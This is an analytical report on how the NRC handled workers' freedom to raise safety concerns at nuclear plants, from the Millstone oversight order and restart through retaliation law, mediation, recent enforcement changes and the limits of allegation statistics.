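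The company also created an Employee Concerns Oversight Panel of employees from different levels of the organization. The panel reported to Kenyon, assessed the ECP and surveyed about 300 people each quarter. After an event that might have frightened people, it could run a quick survey to find out whether it had. Restart also required the panel's approval. The panel began in mid-1997 but did little until October, when it had enough full-time members. A year later NRC evaluators thought it had taken on too much, and in November 1998 the company gave it a new charter, with plans to move the surveys to another group.

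### The valve contractors

In the summer of 1997, when Little Harbor was already at work, two contractors were fired after questioning the manual for the plant's motor-operated valves. At about the same time, on 7 August, Kenyon issued a policy saying that employees and contractors could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Little Harbor did its own investigation of the firings. The company concluded that they were retaliatory and reinstated both contractors. The NRC later proposed an $88,000 fine.

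In July the company had also disciplined current and former training staff, which led to allegations of discrimination. Callan wrote that in these cases nobody senior enough had reviewed the decisions beforehand. The company therefore set up an Executive Review Board, made up of the vice president of operations, the human-resources director, the manager of contracts and the manager responsible for work-environment issues. The board reviewed proposed reprimands, suspensions, demotions, removals from duty and dismissals, as well as contractor layoffs. It asked whether each disciplinary action might be discriminatory and whether it could have a chilling effect.

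The board's list left out expense audits, like the one managers ordered for Blanch's group, and poor performance reviews.

NRC staff took the company's handling of these incidents as a sign of progress, because managers had admitted mistakes and corrected them promptly. That was a fair reading, given how the company had handled Blanch's case. But the firings suggest that the new policies had made little difference in at least one department ten months after the order.

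According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) transcript, the company later reviewed 228 completed ECP files going back to December 1996 and found an allegation of possible illegal retaliation in 56 of them. It substantiated three, all from the valve episode, and could not yet settle 17. It also substantiated a chilling effect 16 times in the same 56 files. So in at least 13 cases, the company found that something had discouraged people from speaking up without finding that anyone had broken the NRC's employee-protection rule, and a review that looked only for illegal retaliation would have missed most of the problem.

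### How Little Harbor and the company kept score

Little Harbor graded Millstone on 12 attributes that it thought usually accompany a strong safety culture. Red meant a significant weakness and green meant world class, with yellow minus, yellow and yellow plus in between. A grade of red or yellow minus was too low for restart. Little Harbor grouped the attributes under four restart criteria that the company had written, and graded the criteria too. The team based the grades on its interviews, its investigations and the company's data, and agreed on them after long discussion.

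The company had only to "demonstrate" that it met each criterion, so the closest thing to a passing score was a plain yellow rating from Little Harbor. The company also tracked indicators under each criterion, some with numerical goals.

| Restart criterion | Company's indicators and goals | What it reported on 1 May 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees are willing to raise concerns | Survey answers, judged mainly by trend | 95% of employees surveyed would raise issues through their leadership; more than 97% of leaders rated effective at resolving employees' issues |
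| Managers evaluate, rank and resolve issues effectively | Under 3% of assignments overdue; evaluations scoring at least 3 out of 4 for quality and averaging under 30 days old | Overdue work rose in early April, then fell; the other two goals met |
| The ECP deals effectively with issues that others have not resolved | Average age of concerns down to 45 days | 50 to 55 days; 90% of recent users would use the program again |
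| Line managers find and fix threats to the work environment | Fewer "focus areas" (groups or events where people could not or would not raise or resolve issues), and none that would jeopardize restart | Down from 33 to 8 |

By April 1998 Little Harbor rated all four criteria acceptable, but some of the indicators were weak. The ECP had not met its 45-day target, and the company expected to meet it only after restart. The number of focus areas had dropped partly because the company had stopped counting problems that it caught early. NRC staff accepted the new policy but warned that the total might no longer be a useful indicator.

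Fewer people were asking the ECP for confidentiality, while more were submitting concerns anonymously. David Amerine, the vice president in charge of the work environment, argued that fear must have subsided, because people who signed their names wanted an answer and fewer of them now asked for confidentiality. NRC Chairman Shirley Ann Jackson replied, "Statistics can be read many ways." The same figures would also fit a workforce in which frightened people had stopped giving their names at all. In April, 6 of the 20 concerns were anonymous and 2 were confidential, too few to decide between these explanations.

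NRC staff were more impressed by where workers took their concerns. The company received 96 concerns in 1996 and 199 in 1997, while allegations to the NRC barely changed, going from 71 to 74. Millstone still had more allegations than any other plant in 1997, but workers were now going to the company far more often than to the regulator. Given Millstone's history, this was one of the more convincing signs of recovery.

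### What the interviews could show

Little Harbor relied mainly on structured interviews. Its staff interviewed 239 workers in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, drawn from every work group. Apart from some volunteers, the two rounds involved different people. The workers answered yes-or-no questions, gave ratings from 1 to 5 and commented in their own words.

In February, everyone interviewed said they would report a problem that could affect safe operation, and 98 percent said they would take it to the NRC if necessary. Average confidence that the plant would deal with safety concerns was 4.5, up from 4.3 the previous summer. When people interviewed in 1997 recalled how confident they had been in mid-1996, the average was 3.3.

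The unanimous answer does not show that conditions had improved, because Little Harbor had heard the same answer in the summer of 1997. The valve firings happened that summer, and only 50 to 60 percent of workers were willing to use the ECP.

The sample also included only 18 contractors among its 298 people, although contractors had returned about a third of the 2,597 responses to a company survey in November. This mattered because the two workers fired in the valve episode were contractors. Even if the sample had been random and everyone had answered honestly, the result would be statistically compatible with about 1 percent of the workforce, or some 25 people, being unwilling to speak. Silence from so few people could matter, because a handful of engineers had found the most important problems at Millstone.

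Workers had a reason to give favourable answers, since their jobs depended on the plant restarting. That spring, employees collected more than 1,500 signatures on a petition expressing confidence in management and raised $4,000 for a newspaper advertisement. Kenyon offered this as evidence of restored trust. It may have been, but employees might also have signed because they feared the plant would stay closed.

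Little Harbor did look for this kind of pressure. When more people than before said that restart was affecting willingness to raise safety issues, it contacted some of them again. It found no case in which a manager had told anyone that a concern would delay restart, and it attributed the answers to talk among colleagues. This is somewhat reassuring, but talk among colleagues can also discourage people from raising concerns.

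### What one plant can show about oversight

Millstone probably improved, but it is harder to say how much Little Harbor contributed, because Northeast was also replacing its leaders, expanding the ECP and losing money on three idle reactors. For comparison, there is no similar plant that went through the same crisis without a third party. A plant as bad as Millstone was in 1996 was also likely to get somewhat better in any case.

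Most of the general improvement at Millstone seems to have come before Little Harbor could have had much effect. Employees rated their managers on a scale of 1 to 8, and the average rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997, but only to 5.80 by November 1997. Confidence in how the plant dealt with safety concerns similarly rose a full point before Little Harbor's first interviews and 0.2 points afterwards. Hindsight may have inflated the full-point gain, but the company collected the manager ratings at the time. New leadership and the threat of a long shutdown are likelier causes of the improvement. Managers may also have behaved better from late 1996 because they knew that outsiders were coming.

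Little Harbor's influence is more plausible in the case of the ECP. In June 1997, little more than half of workers were willing to use the program. Little Harbor then criticized it in detail, the company corrected it, and by February 1998 about 93 percent of workers said they would use it if they needed to. This is still only a before-and-after comparison, but the improvement was in the program Little Harbor had criticized, and it followed that criticism.

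The Millstone case does not show whether a third party would achieve much at a company free to keep operating. Little Harbor could make recommendations, but the company took them seriously at least partly because the NRC would not let it restart until it had dealt with its treatment of workers.

### Restart

At the May 1998 briefing, Little Harbor said that Millstone was ready for the commissioners to consider restarting Unit 3. Amerine acknowledged that Little Harbor had also stressed how tenuous the achievement was. It thought the work environment would be firmly established only when the company could maintain it without such extraordinary resources.

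The briefing also covered a dispute over vibration in some of Unit 3's piping. In late 1997 the plant's internal oversight group suspected that a modification would cause excessive vibration, and the line engineers disagreed. The group filed a condition report, pressed for more sensors during testing and questioned the supplier's calculation. Engineers eventually discovered that the calculation accounted for movement in only one direction and that the flow restrictors were on the wrong side of the expansion joints. When workers took the piping apart to correct this, they found internal damage.

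Kenyon thought the episode showed that managers now listened. David Lochbaum, the critic from the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought schedule pressure had played a part, and wanted inspectors or outside mentors present around the clock during restart. Both may have been right, since the group got its answer, but only after months of argument and some broken equipment.

Later that month the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that the company had made enough progress on employee concerns, provided that Little Harbor stayed. The commissioners authorized restart on 15 June and asked that third-party oversight end as soon as feasible. Unit 3 started up in July.

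### Whether the consultant was independent

Six months later, in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999), the NRC staff recommended that the commissioners close the order and addressed an awkward question about Little Harbor's future.

The company had chosen and hired Little Harbor. Little Harbor's contract barred it from working at any Northeast facility for 12 months after the order closed, so that it would not flatter the company in the hope of more work. In December 1998 the company said it wanted to keep using Little Harbor for periodic assessments, which meant changing the contract. Travers had no objection. He considered Little Harbor's work independent and appropriately critical, and several local people had asked for it to stay in some capacity.

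These were good reasons to keep Little Harbor, but waiving the bar sets a poor precedent. Such a rule influences consultants only if they expect it to be enforced. If a regulator waives it for a firm that has done well, the next firm can hope for the same treatment and so has a reason to stay on good terms with the client.

The bar also did not address the opposite incentive. Little Harbor had work as long as the order stayed in force, so it stood to gain from finding that problems remained. In November 1998 it nevertheless told the NRC that it would support ending its role. That counts in its favour, but less so because the utility was about to offer it more work.

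By then Little Harbor was also advising the company on how to respond to concerns. Such advice is useful, but giving it makes it harder for a consultant to judge the results as an outsider. The NRC had partly guarded against this problem by doing its own evaluations, though Callan acknowledged that its staff relied "considerably" on Little Harbor's findings.

### The vote to close the order

Travers argued that the company had sustained its improvement for seven months with little involvement from Little Harbor. NRC teams had spent a week evaluating the site in August 1998 and another in October. Allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially over the previous four or five months, and survey results remained good. But Travers also saw "some fragility" in the programs, and the company was about to reorganize its management. He thought further inspections and the company's planned outside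 audits would be useful.

Jackson (1999), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, acknowledged the improvement but objected that the staff's case rested partly on audits that the company had only proposed. She wanted the audits to be binding, through a modified order or a licence amendment, until the NRC had decided whether to restart Unit 2 and the effects of the reorganization had passed. Commissioner Nils Diaz, by contrast, thought the agency had overreacted at Millstone.

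The company's record partly supported Jackson's position. In March 1998 it had told the NRC that it would not change the organization responsible for the work environment until Unit 2 restarted. By the autumn, with Unit 2 still shut down, it was planning to restructure that organization as part of the wider reorganization. The change may have been sensible, but it shows how easily a company can revise a voluntary commitment. Binding audits would also have added little burden if the company meant to have them anyway. But a company that has met the terms of an order can reasonably expect the regulator to lift it. If the regulator keeps adding terms, other companies will have less reason to cooperate.

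After a briefing in January 1999, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked its staff how they would inspect Millstone's work environment in future and what would lead them to increase oversight again. On 9 March, Diaz and three other commissioners approved the staff's recommendation, and Jackson disapproved it in part, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999).

When Travers made his recommendation, the NRC had not yet announced what it would do about the valve firings, and he did not expect it to do so until the commissioners had acted on the order. As a result, the agency had not published its decision on the most serious retaliation under the order when the commissioners were considering whether the conditions that prompted the order were gone.

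In 1999 an NRC review found enough evidence to support a finding of discrimination in two of three earlier cases at Northeast. It recommended no enforcement action in either, because the company seemed to have responded well to the remedies the agency had already imposed. Workers who already believed that managers got away with retaliation would have had two more examples. Some enforcement over the old cases did continue, including that April's notice concerning Eric DeBarba.

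## What the NRC expects of plants and what the law compels

No NRC regulation requires a nuclear plant to have a safety-conscious work environment. Northeast Utilities had to create one at Millstone because the NRC ordered it to. The NRC has stated in policy and guidance documents that it expects other plants to have one, and a law forbids employers to punish workers for raising safety concerns. The NRC cannot directly enforce its expectation, which covers the whole atmosphere of a workplace. The law is enforceable, but it applies only when an employer has done something specific to a particular person.

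### The 1996 policy statement

The main source of the expectation is the NRC's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), a policy statement issued that May. It grew out of a review of whistleblower protection that the agency began in July 1993. The reviewers published their report, NUREG-1499, in January 1994. According to Taylor (1996), in *Policy Statement, "Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry"*, a paper to the commissioners from the NRC's top staff official at the time, the reviewers thought that managers had to cultivate a good environment from within and that prescriptive requirements could not produce one. They therefore recommended a policy statement.

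Much of the NRC's advice concerns what managers do after a worker complains of retaliation. Senior managers should be told of the complaint and make sure someone at the right level reconsiders the disputed decision. They may still conclude that the worker deserved the punishment. If they do, and coworkers know that the worker had raised concerns, the NRC suggests telling those coworkers, as far as privacy allows, that managers reviewed the decision, why it was not retaliation, and that concerns are still welcome. This is sensible because coworkers will otherwise come up with their own explanations.

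Managers can also keep paying the worker, or restore lost pay, until the dispute is settled. The NRC calls this a holding period and leaves it voluntary.

The licensee is responsible for how its contractors treat their own employees. If a contractor retaliates, the NRC may act against both companies. The NRC considers how well the licensee supervised the contractor and what the licensee did when it learned of the case. The NRC suggests that licensees write contracts that let them see a contractor's investigations, conduct their own and order a remedy.

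The NRC was more tentative about employee concerns programs. It described them as possible "escape valves" for people who do not want to use the normal channels, and named an open-door policy, an ombudsman or the quality assurance group as alternatives. It thought visible support from management and employees' opinion of a program mattered most to its success. But plants are not required to have one. The NRC wrote that the advice in the statement does "not establish new requirements".

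The draft had drawn 28 comments. Industry commenters found it too prescriptive and opposed the emphasis on concerns programs, the responsibility for contractors and the holding period. The National Nuclear Safety Network thought a policy statement was unnecessary and wanted the NRC to enforce its existing rules. It suggested automatic sanctions like those for workers who fail drug tests. Taylor replied that a drug test gives a clear result, whereas proof of retaliation almost always depends on circumstantial evidence and requires a complex investigation.

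One dispute was over whether workers could go straight to the NRC. In June 1994 the Secretary of Labor ruled, in a case brought by a Florida Power & Light employee, Saporito, that an employer may not fire someone for taking a concern to the NRC and refusing to tell management what it is. The NRC's chairman wrote to the Secretary that employees should also inform the licensee. The NRC's draft then said that, with limited exceptions, employees who told the agency still had a duty to tell the licensee. Several commenters objected that this would deter frightened workers from going to the NRC, and the Labor Department asked for a change. The NRC deleted the passage. In the final version, the NRC still expects workers to tell their employer before or at the same time as they tell the agency, but does not require it. The NRC also warns employers that it will look closely if they punish anyone for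 coming to it first.

### The 2005 guidance

Under the NRC's 2005 guidance, all licensees and contractors should maintain a SCWE, "although not required by regulation". The NRC wrote the guidance partly because it was still finding weak work environments at every type of facility it regulated. It had also received a petition in August 1999 for a rule on SCWE training for managers, which it denied in April 2004. The guidance covers the content of such training instead.

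The document also contains model policies, ways to reward people who report problems, and tools for surveying staff. The NRC based these on inspections of troubled plants and reviews of successful ones. But it told licensees that its inspectors would not use the new material to assess them, so a licensee could ignore it without facing additional scrutiny.

Callan (1997) explained in *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments* that a SCWE "is not an enforceable requirement", but that the NRC can use two kinds of rule to cite a plant after the lack of one has caused harm. If fear keeps a fault hidden, the plant may have broken the quality assurance rule that requires it to identify and correct such faults. If a manager punishes someone for reporting the fault, the plant has broken the rule against discrimination.

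### The law against retaliation

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 forbids nuclear employers to discriminate against workers for protected activity. The NRC's rule for reactor licensees, 10 CFR 50.7, contains the same prohibition. Before the NRC investigates a claim, it asks whether the worker has made a "prima facie showing", which means providing facts that support a reasonable inference of discrimination but need not prove it.

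Suppose the engineer from the earlier example signs a condition report in March saying that the valve calculation may violate NRC requirements. Her supervisor reads it. In May he gives her the lowest performance rating in her group, after several years of good ones, and she loses her annual bonus. She needs facts on four points:

1. **She engaged in protected activity.** Telling her employer about a possible violation counts. So would telling the NRC, testifying before Congress, or refusing to do something unlawful after pointing out that it was unlawful.
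2. **Her employer took an adverse action against her.** This means a change for the worse in her pay or in the terms, conditions or privileges of her job. The lost bonus qualifies.
3. **The people responsible knew about her protected activity.** The supervisor had read her report.
4. **Her protected activity was at least part of the reason.** She has no direct evidence of his motive, but the timing and the sudden break with her earlier reviews support the inference.

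Small changes to these facts would weaken her claim. Anonymity can protect a worker from retaliation, but if she had left the report unsigned, she might be unable to show that the supervisor knew it was hers. If the supervisor had written to her in January about missed deadlines, the low rating would have a more innocent explanation, and the law does not protect people who raise concerns from discipline they would have received anyway. If her colleagues had merely stopped talking to her, as George Galatis said happened to him at Millstone, she might have no adverse action to report.

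### How much harm counts

The NRC tried to apply a broader idea of adverse action to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, and failed. In August 2020 it cited TVA for four violations of the employee-protection rule. The fine was unusually large, at more than $600,000. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that the agency's proposed fines for all violations had averaged just over $200,000 a year from 2014 to 2018.

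Some of the facts looked bad for TVA. Its lawyers had described a former employee as "disrespectful" to a director. According to the law bulletin *Nuclear Employer Alert*, the lawyers cited as examples that the employee had raised concerns about a chilled work environment in an interview with them and had complained to a vice president about reprisal.

But three of the four violations depended on what counts as an adverse action. In two, a TVA manager had filed a complaint about a hostile work environment and TVA had investigated it. In the third, TVA had put an employee on paid leave. NRC staff argued that the complaint and investigation qualified because they "could well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from engaging in protected activity". In November 2021 a board of NRC administrative judges unanimously rejected this standard, according to *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against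 TVA* (2021) by Pillsbury, TVA's law firm. The judges held that an adverse action must change someone's pay or conditions of employment, and that a reasonable period of paid leave does not do so, though an extremely slow investigation during the leave might.

Within days, the NRC staff withdrew all four violations and the fine, so the commissioners never ruled on the question. The board had not decided the fourth violation, which the staff had rated most severe, partly because of the vice president's seniority.

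The judges had a good practical reason for their decision, since employers must be able to investigate complaints, including complaints of retaliation. But the standard they rejected was close to the NRC's definition of a chilling effect. On their reading, a manager doesn't necessarily break the rule by doing something that would discourage a reasonable person from speaking up. The expense audit that Millstone's managers ordered of Paul Blanch's group might be hard to challenge on its own today unless it affected someone's pay or position.

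### Two agencies and two kinds of remedy

The engineer can complain to the Labor Department, the NRC or both. If the Labor Department finds that her employer discriminated against her, it can order back pay and compensatory damages, and reinstatement if she has lost her job. The NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns* explains that the agency cannot get her any personal remedy. The NRC can fine the company, suspend or revoke its licence, and act against individuals. By 1997 it had barred one senior manager from licensed work for five years for his part in intimidating an employee.

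The worker can still take part in the NRC's case. Before deciding on a penalty, the agency may hold a conference with the employer, where it normally lets her make a statement and comment on the employer's presentation. The employer can then respond.

This division is reasonable, because compensating a worker and deterring employers serve different purposes. But it gives the worker little reason to pursue the NRC case, the one most concerned with her coworkers. She would have to let the NRC give her name to her employer and wait perhaps a year for the investigation, and she would get no money even if the agency agreed with her. The NRC may also decide not to investigate while the Labor Department is doing so. In 1997 the commissioners told staff to base that decision on factors including whether the plant had a recent history of discrimination, whether the case was especially serious and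 whether the work environment seemed to be deteriorating.

NRC fines may not deter a large utility much. PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026), a summary from a policy-tracking service, puts the 2026 maximum at $372,240 per violation per day. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed $203,400 in fines in 2025 for violations of all kinds, spread over 12 cases. The average was about $17,000 per case, though that includes licensees much smaller than power plants. Bad publicity and closer attention from the NRC probably worry a reactor operator more.

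### Mediation before an investigation

When a claim meets the prima facie test, the NRC can offer mediation before it investigates. A neutral third party helps the worker and the employer try to settle. Both have to agree to take part, and either can leave at any time. If they don't settle, the worker can still ask for an investigation. If they do, the NRC neither investigates nor penalizes the employer for discrimination. It treats a settlement from a company's own mediation the same way.

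The NRC argues that mediation can limit the damage to the work environment faster than an investigation can. Mediation could get the engineer her bonus back within months, and it could be the only part of the NRC's process that gets her anything. Her coworkers may benefit less, because a settlement produces no official finding on whether the supervisor retaliated. If she takes a payment and leaves, they may conclude that people who raise concerns lose their jobs.

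### What became of the claims from 2024

In 2024, 41 percent of the reactor discrimination concerns met the prima facie test, up from 39 percent in 2023, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. By 30 April 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the concerns it received in 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open. The agency offered mediation 18 times in 2024, and the parties agreed to it eight times. By mid-April 2025, only one case mediated in 2024 had settled, and it came from an allegation made before 2024. Two others were still open. In the past, about half of mediated cases settled.

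The NRC's figures do not show which element of the test the other 59 percent of claims failed, so they cannot be used to separate weak claims from those that were merely hard to document. Some claims are surely weak, because a worker facing dismissal for poor performance has a reason to describe the dispute as retaliation. But a worker who was punished for reporting a fault may also fail the test because she cannot show what her manager knew.

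The absence of substantiated claims is even weaker evidence of the claims' quality. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had closed only 26 percent of the claims that met the test, and in 83 percent of those closures the worker had withdrawn after an offer of mediation or an investigation. Only about 4 percent of the claims that met the test had closed for some other reason. The percentages would fit 23 claims, with six closed and five of those withdrawn. If those are the real numbers, the NRC had reached its own conclusion on at most one claim.

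The high share of withdrawals is better evidence that workers give up, at least among the cases that close early, but it does not show why. Some may have become afraid to continue once they found out that their employer would learn their names. Others may have decided to rely on the Labor Department, settled privately or realized that their evidence was weak. The figures also omit slow cases, which may involve the most determined workers. Final outcomes for each year's claims, with the reasons for withdrawal, would be much more informative than a count taken four months after the year ends.

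Some evidence also suggests that the legal test misses much of the problem. In 2024 NRC inspectors confirmed that the operations department at the St. Lucie plant in Florida was chilled. The plant's workers made six discrimination complaints to the NRC that year, half of them involving operations. The NRC substantiated none, and a third of the workers chose not to pursue theirs. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists plants with claims that met the prima facie test between January 2022 and June 2026. St. Lucie is not on the list, so apparently none of the six complaints met the test.

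Those six complaints may have had no merit, but the inspectors found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. Managers can do that without cutting anyone's pay. When Millstone reviewed its own files, it confirmed many more chilling effects than cases of illegal retaliation. So a low number of substantiated discrimination claims is poor evidence that people at a plant feel free to speak.

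### The rule the NRC considered in 1997

After Millstone, the NRC considered making the expectation binding. In February 1997 it asked for comments on its *Safety-Conscious Work Environment* (1997), which included draft language for a regulation. It could also have put the same approach in its enforcement policy or a new policy statement, but only a regulation would have required plants to have a SCWE.

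Under the draft, every licensee would have had to "establish and maintain" one. The NRC would have watched for signs of deterioration, such as findings of discrimination, more complaints of harassment, or a rise in allegations to the NRC as workers used the plant's own channels less. No single sign would have been decisive. If senior NRC staff concluded that a plant had failed, they could have ordered it to set up a concerns program, pay for an independent survey or accept an oversight group like the one at Millstone.

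They could also have ordered a holding period. If the valve engineer had lost her job, the company would have had to keep paying her while it investigated and made a final decision. It would then have had to pay her for two more weeks, to give her time to file with the Labor Department, and, if she filed, until the department made its initial finding. She would have kept the money even if she lost her case. The company could have put her on leave or in another job in the meantime. The NRC wanted this because, under section 211 as it then worked, the Labor Department could temporarily restore a worker's pay only after an administrative law judge had found discrimination. Until then, coworkers could see someone who had raised a concern go without a salary.

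The NRC thought a standard approach would let companies know in advance what would happen if their work environment deteriorated, so they might act sooner and have less reason to challenge the agency's orders. It also thought that spotting a decline early would take much less effort than restoring trust after workers had lost it, and that good performers would face few new obligations. The NRC raised the possibility of requiring holding periods and regular surveys at every plant, but acknowledged that the costs might exceed the benefits where retaliation was rare.

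The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, called the plan an "unjustified radical departure from existing policy". It argued that the NRC would judge plants subjectively, and that a wrong judgement could damage morale and make workers think their managers handled concerns unfairly. It also said that the NRC had no authority to impose a holding period, and that such a period would encourage baseless complaints and discourage early settlements.

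More surprisingly, the Union of Concerned Scientists also opposed the plan. It thought the 1996 policy statement was sufficient if the NRC enforced its existing rules rigorously and consistently, and it took no position on the holding period. Local 97 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers supported the proposal and considered the current rules inadequate. The consultancy Cheney & Associates expected the proposal to fail like earlier strategies that neither the government nor companies had respected. It suggested criminal penalties for workers who failed to report a problem they had found.

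Almost all of the 31 comments opposed new requirements, but 18 came from companies that owned or ran reactors and only one came from a union, so the count is weak evidence of what nuclear workers wanted.

In November 1997 Callan recommended dropping the plan, and the commissioners all agreed. The NRC published *Safety-Conscious Work Environment; Withdrawal of Proposal* (1998) the following February, saying that its existing powers were sufficient and that it needed the flexibility to handle each plant differently. It still wanted to look for early signs of trouble, though Commissioner Diaz thought the staff had more urgent work. NRC staff had also drafted a bill to get workers paid sooner by making reinstatement take effect after the Labor Department's initial finding, and had sent it to that department for review.

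The objection that the NRC would have to make subjective judgements was fair, and the agency had admitted as much. But NEI's claim that the NRC's existing inspections could identify problem plants in good time soon looked doubtful. Five months after the withdrawal, Callan (1998) told the commissioners in *Proposed Options for Assessing a Licensee's Safety Conscious Work Environment* that the staff had not been applying their guidance on work environments fully or consistently. He wrote that this was partly because they hesitated to judge work environments when the subject was covered only by a policy statement and not by a binding rule. Using the guidance, staff could find signs of a possible problem but could not confirm it or determine how far it had spread.

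This is the best evidence that making the expectation voluntary had a practical downside. NRC inspectors are used to checking plants against written requirements, and here they had none. Even a vague regulation would at least have made judging the workplace harder to neglect, though it might not have helped much, because inspectors would still have had to decide what a healthy workplace looked like.

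Callan offered the commissioners five options, including surveys run by the NRC itself, and also raised the possibility of ending independent assessment. He recommended the cheapest option, continuing case by case with clearer guidance and better training for inspectors. Chairman Jackson and Commissioner McGaffigan approved it, while Diaz preferred to stop, according to the NRC's *Voting Summary* (1998). Under this option, staff would take no further action if a worker's report of a chilled environment lacked enough detail to investigate and the worker refused to let the NRC contact the plant, which would leave out some of the most frightened workers.

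### What has changed under Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance documents. The revision could include both the binding rules and the voluntary guidance on work environments. Section 211 is a statute, so only Congress can amend it.

As of late 2026, the core provisions appear to be intact. The NRC's *Commission Policy Statements* still listed the 1996 statement in August 2026. In July 2026, the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still contained a counterpart to 50.7 for reactors licensed under a newer procedure. The NRC's *Safety Conscious Work Environment* page still referred companies to the 1996 statement and the 2005 guidance in November 2025.

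The enforcement documents have changed more. A revised enforcement policy took effect on 27 February 2026, but the changes the NRC (2026) listed do not mention employee protection. Most predate the executive order, and the agency had asked for comments on them in 2020. The commissioners have also told staff to propose any further changes that follow from the order, according to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025).

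In July 2026 the NRC updated its enforcement manual. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) lists a clarification of when staff would consider a fine for discrimination, and a new topic on enforcement against allegers who have committed deliberate misconduct. The new topic could matter to workers who helped falsify a record and later want to report it. They might come forward if promised leniency, but would probably stay quiet if threatened with punishment. The notice gives only the topic, so it does not show which approach the NRC is more likely to take.

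The larger uncertainty is a rule that the NRC proposed on 1 July 2026. According to Power Magazine, it combines 17 measures and would amend several parts of the NRC's regulations, including Part 50, which contains the rule against discrimination (50.7). The proposal also covers quality assurance. If the final rule weakens the duty to identify and correct faults, the NRC could find it harder to cite a plant where fear has kept faults hidden, even if 50.7 stays the same.

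## What allegation counts by site can and cannot show

Because no rule requires a plant to have a safety-conscious work environment, the NRC has to look for signs that one is missing. One sign it checks at every plant is the number of allegations from the plant's own workers. It publishes these counts, so anyone can compare plants or follow one plant over several years. A high count is a good reason to look at a plant more closely, but a low count is much harder to interpret because satisfied workers and frightened workers may both stay quiet.

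### The public tables

The NRC's *Statistics on Allegations* links to six tables, which staff update by the 15th of each month with data from the month before. The main table counts allegations from everyone outside the NRC. The other five are subsets of it:

- allegations from onsite sources, meaning current and former employees and contractors, plus anonymous callers, whom the NRC assumes to be plant workers
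- discrimination allegations that meet the prima facie test
- allegations that are still open
- allegations in which the NRC has substantiated at least one concern
- substantiated allegations that led to a violation, an order or some other formal action

The NRC's table of formal actions, *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response*, lists only three allegations at operating plants from January 2022 to June 2026, one each at Columbia in Washington State, Hatch in Georgia and Quad Cities in Illinois. St. Lucie is not listed, although inspectors confirmed in 2024 that its operations department had a chilled work environment, so a plant's absence from the table does not show that it had no problem.

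The onsite table is the best guide to a plant's work environment, because the main table includes people who have never worked at the plant. In the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, the 2023 count is four higher than the onsite count at each of Farley, Hatch, the older reactors at Vogtle and the new reactors at Vogtle, all of which Southern Nuclear runs. The NRC probably received four complaints about the company and counted them once for each site. The extra four raised Hatch's total from two to six and may have had nothing to do with Hatch.

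### What the national totals hide

The NRC received 268 allegations about reactors, nuclear materials and their suppliers in 2023 and 261 in 2024, its highest totals since 2018. The low was 171 in 2020, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report, Calendar Year 2023*. The total rose by about 40 percent in 2021. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Trends Report Shows Increase in Allegations* (2022) reports that the NRC attributed the low to remote work during the pandemic, which it thought had reduced conflicts, though it could not verify this.

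These totals are a poor measure of fear among workers. About a third of the 2023 allegations concerned nuclear materials, a category that includes gunsights and smoke detectors, and some came from consumers worried about radioactive products for sale online. Companies also use the program to report suspected wrongdoing by their own staff to the NRC. In 2024, companies submitted 48 percent of all wrongdoing concerns.

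One site can also distort the national trend. Allegations about reactors rose 46 percent between 2020 and 2023, from 125 to 182. Over the same period, onsite allegations from the two reactors under construction at Vogtle fell from 24 to 5 as the project came to an end. Excluding those two reactors, allegations rose about 75 percent.

The national number of concerns about a chilling effect at reactors fell by 40 percent in 2024, from 56 to about 34. But St. Lucie had serious problems that year and accounted for 10 of those 34.

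In early 2026 the NRC's list of *Allegations Annual Reports* still ended with 2024, so the monthly tables are the best guide to later years. In the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received*, which runs to May 2026, the counts for operating sites total 159 for 2024 and 133 for 2025. Drops at St. Lucie, from 20 to 2, and Quad Cities, from 11 to 3, account for the entire 16 percent decline. The other sites together had 128 in both years.

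### How often the allegations turn out to be true

Between 2020 and 2024, the NRC substantiated 18 to 26 percent of reactor allegations each year. The rate peaked at 26 percent in 2023 and fell to 18 percent in 2024. For nuclear materials allegations, the rate was 56 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, though some 2024 cases were still open.

As in the valve example, a worker can be right about the facts without the NRC substantiating her concern, so it doesn't follow that about four in five workers who contact the NRC about a reactor are wrong. A worker can also be wrong about a pump but right that his supervisor would have punished him for asking about it.

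The substantiation rate is also a poor way to decide which plants deserve attention. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* lists six allegations in 2024 for Harris, a one-reactor plant in North Carolina, two of which the NRC substantiated. Quad Cities had 11, and by May 2026 the NRC had substantiated none of them. NRC staff chose Quad Cities for a closer review in 2024, but not Harris, because they select plants by the number of onsite allegations, whether or not anyone has confirmed them.

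### How the NRC picks plants for review

Staff start with the median number of onsite allegations per operating site, which was three in 2024. They review a one-reactor plant more closely if its count is more than 2.25 times the median. The multiple is 3 for a plant with two reactors and 4.5 for a plant with three, because plants with more workers usually have more allegations. Staff can also classify a site by its workforce. A site with fewer than 800 workers goes in the one-reactor group, and a site with more than 1,000 goes in the three-reactor group. Staff make allowances when a big project temporarily brings in extra workers.

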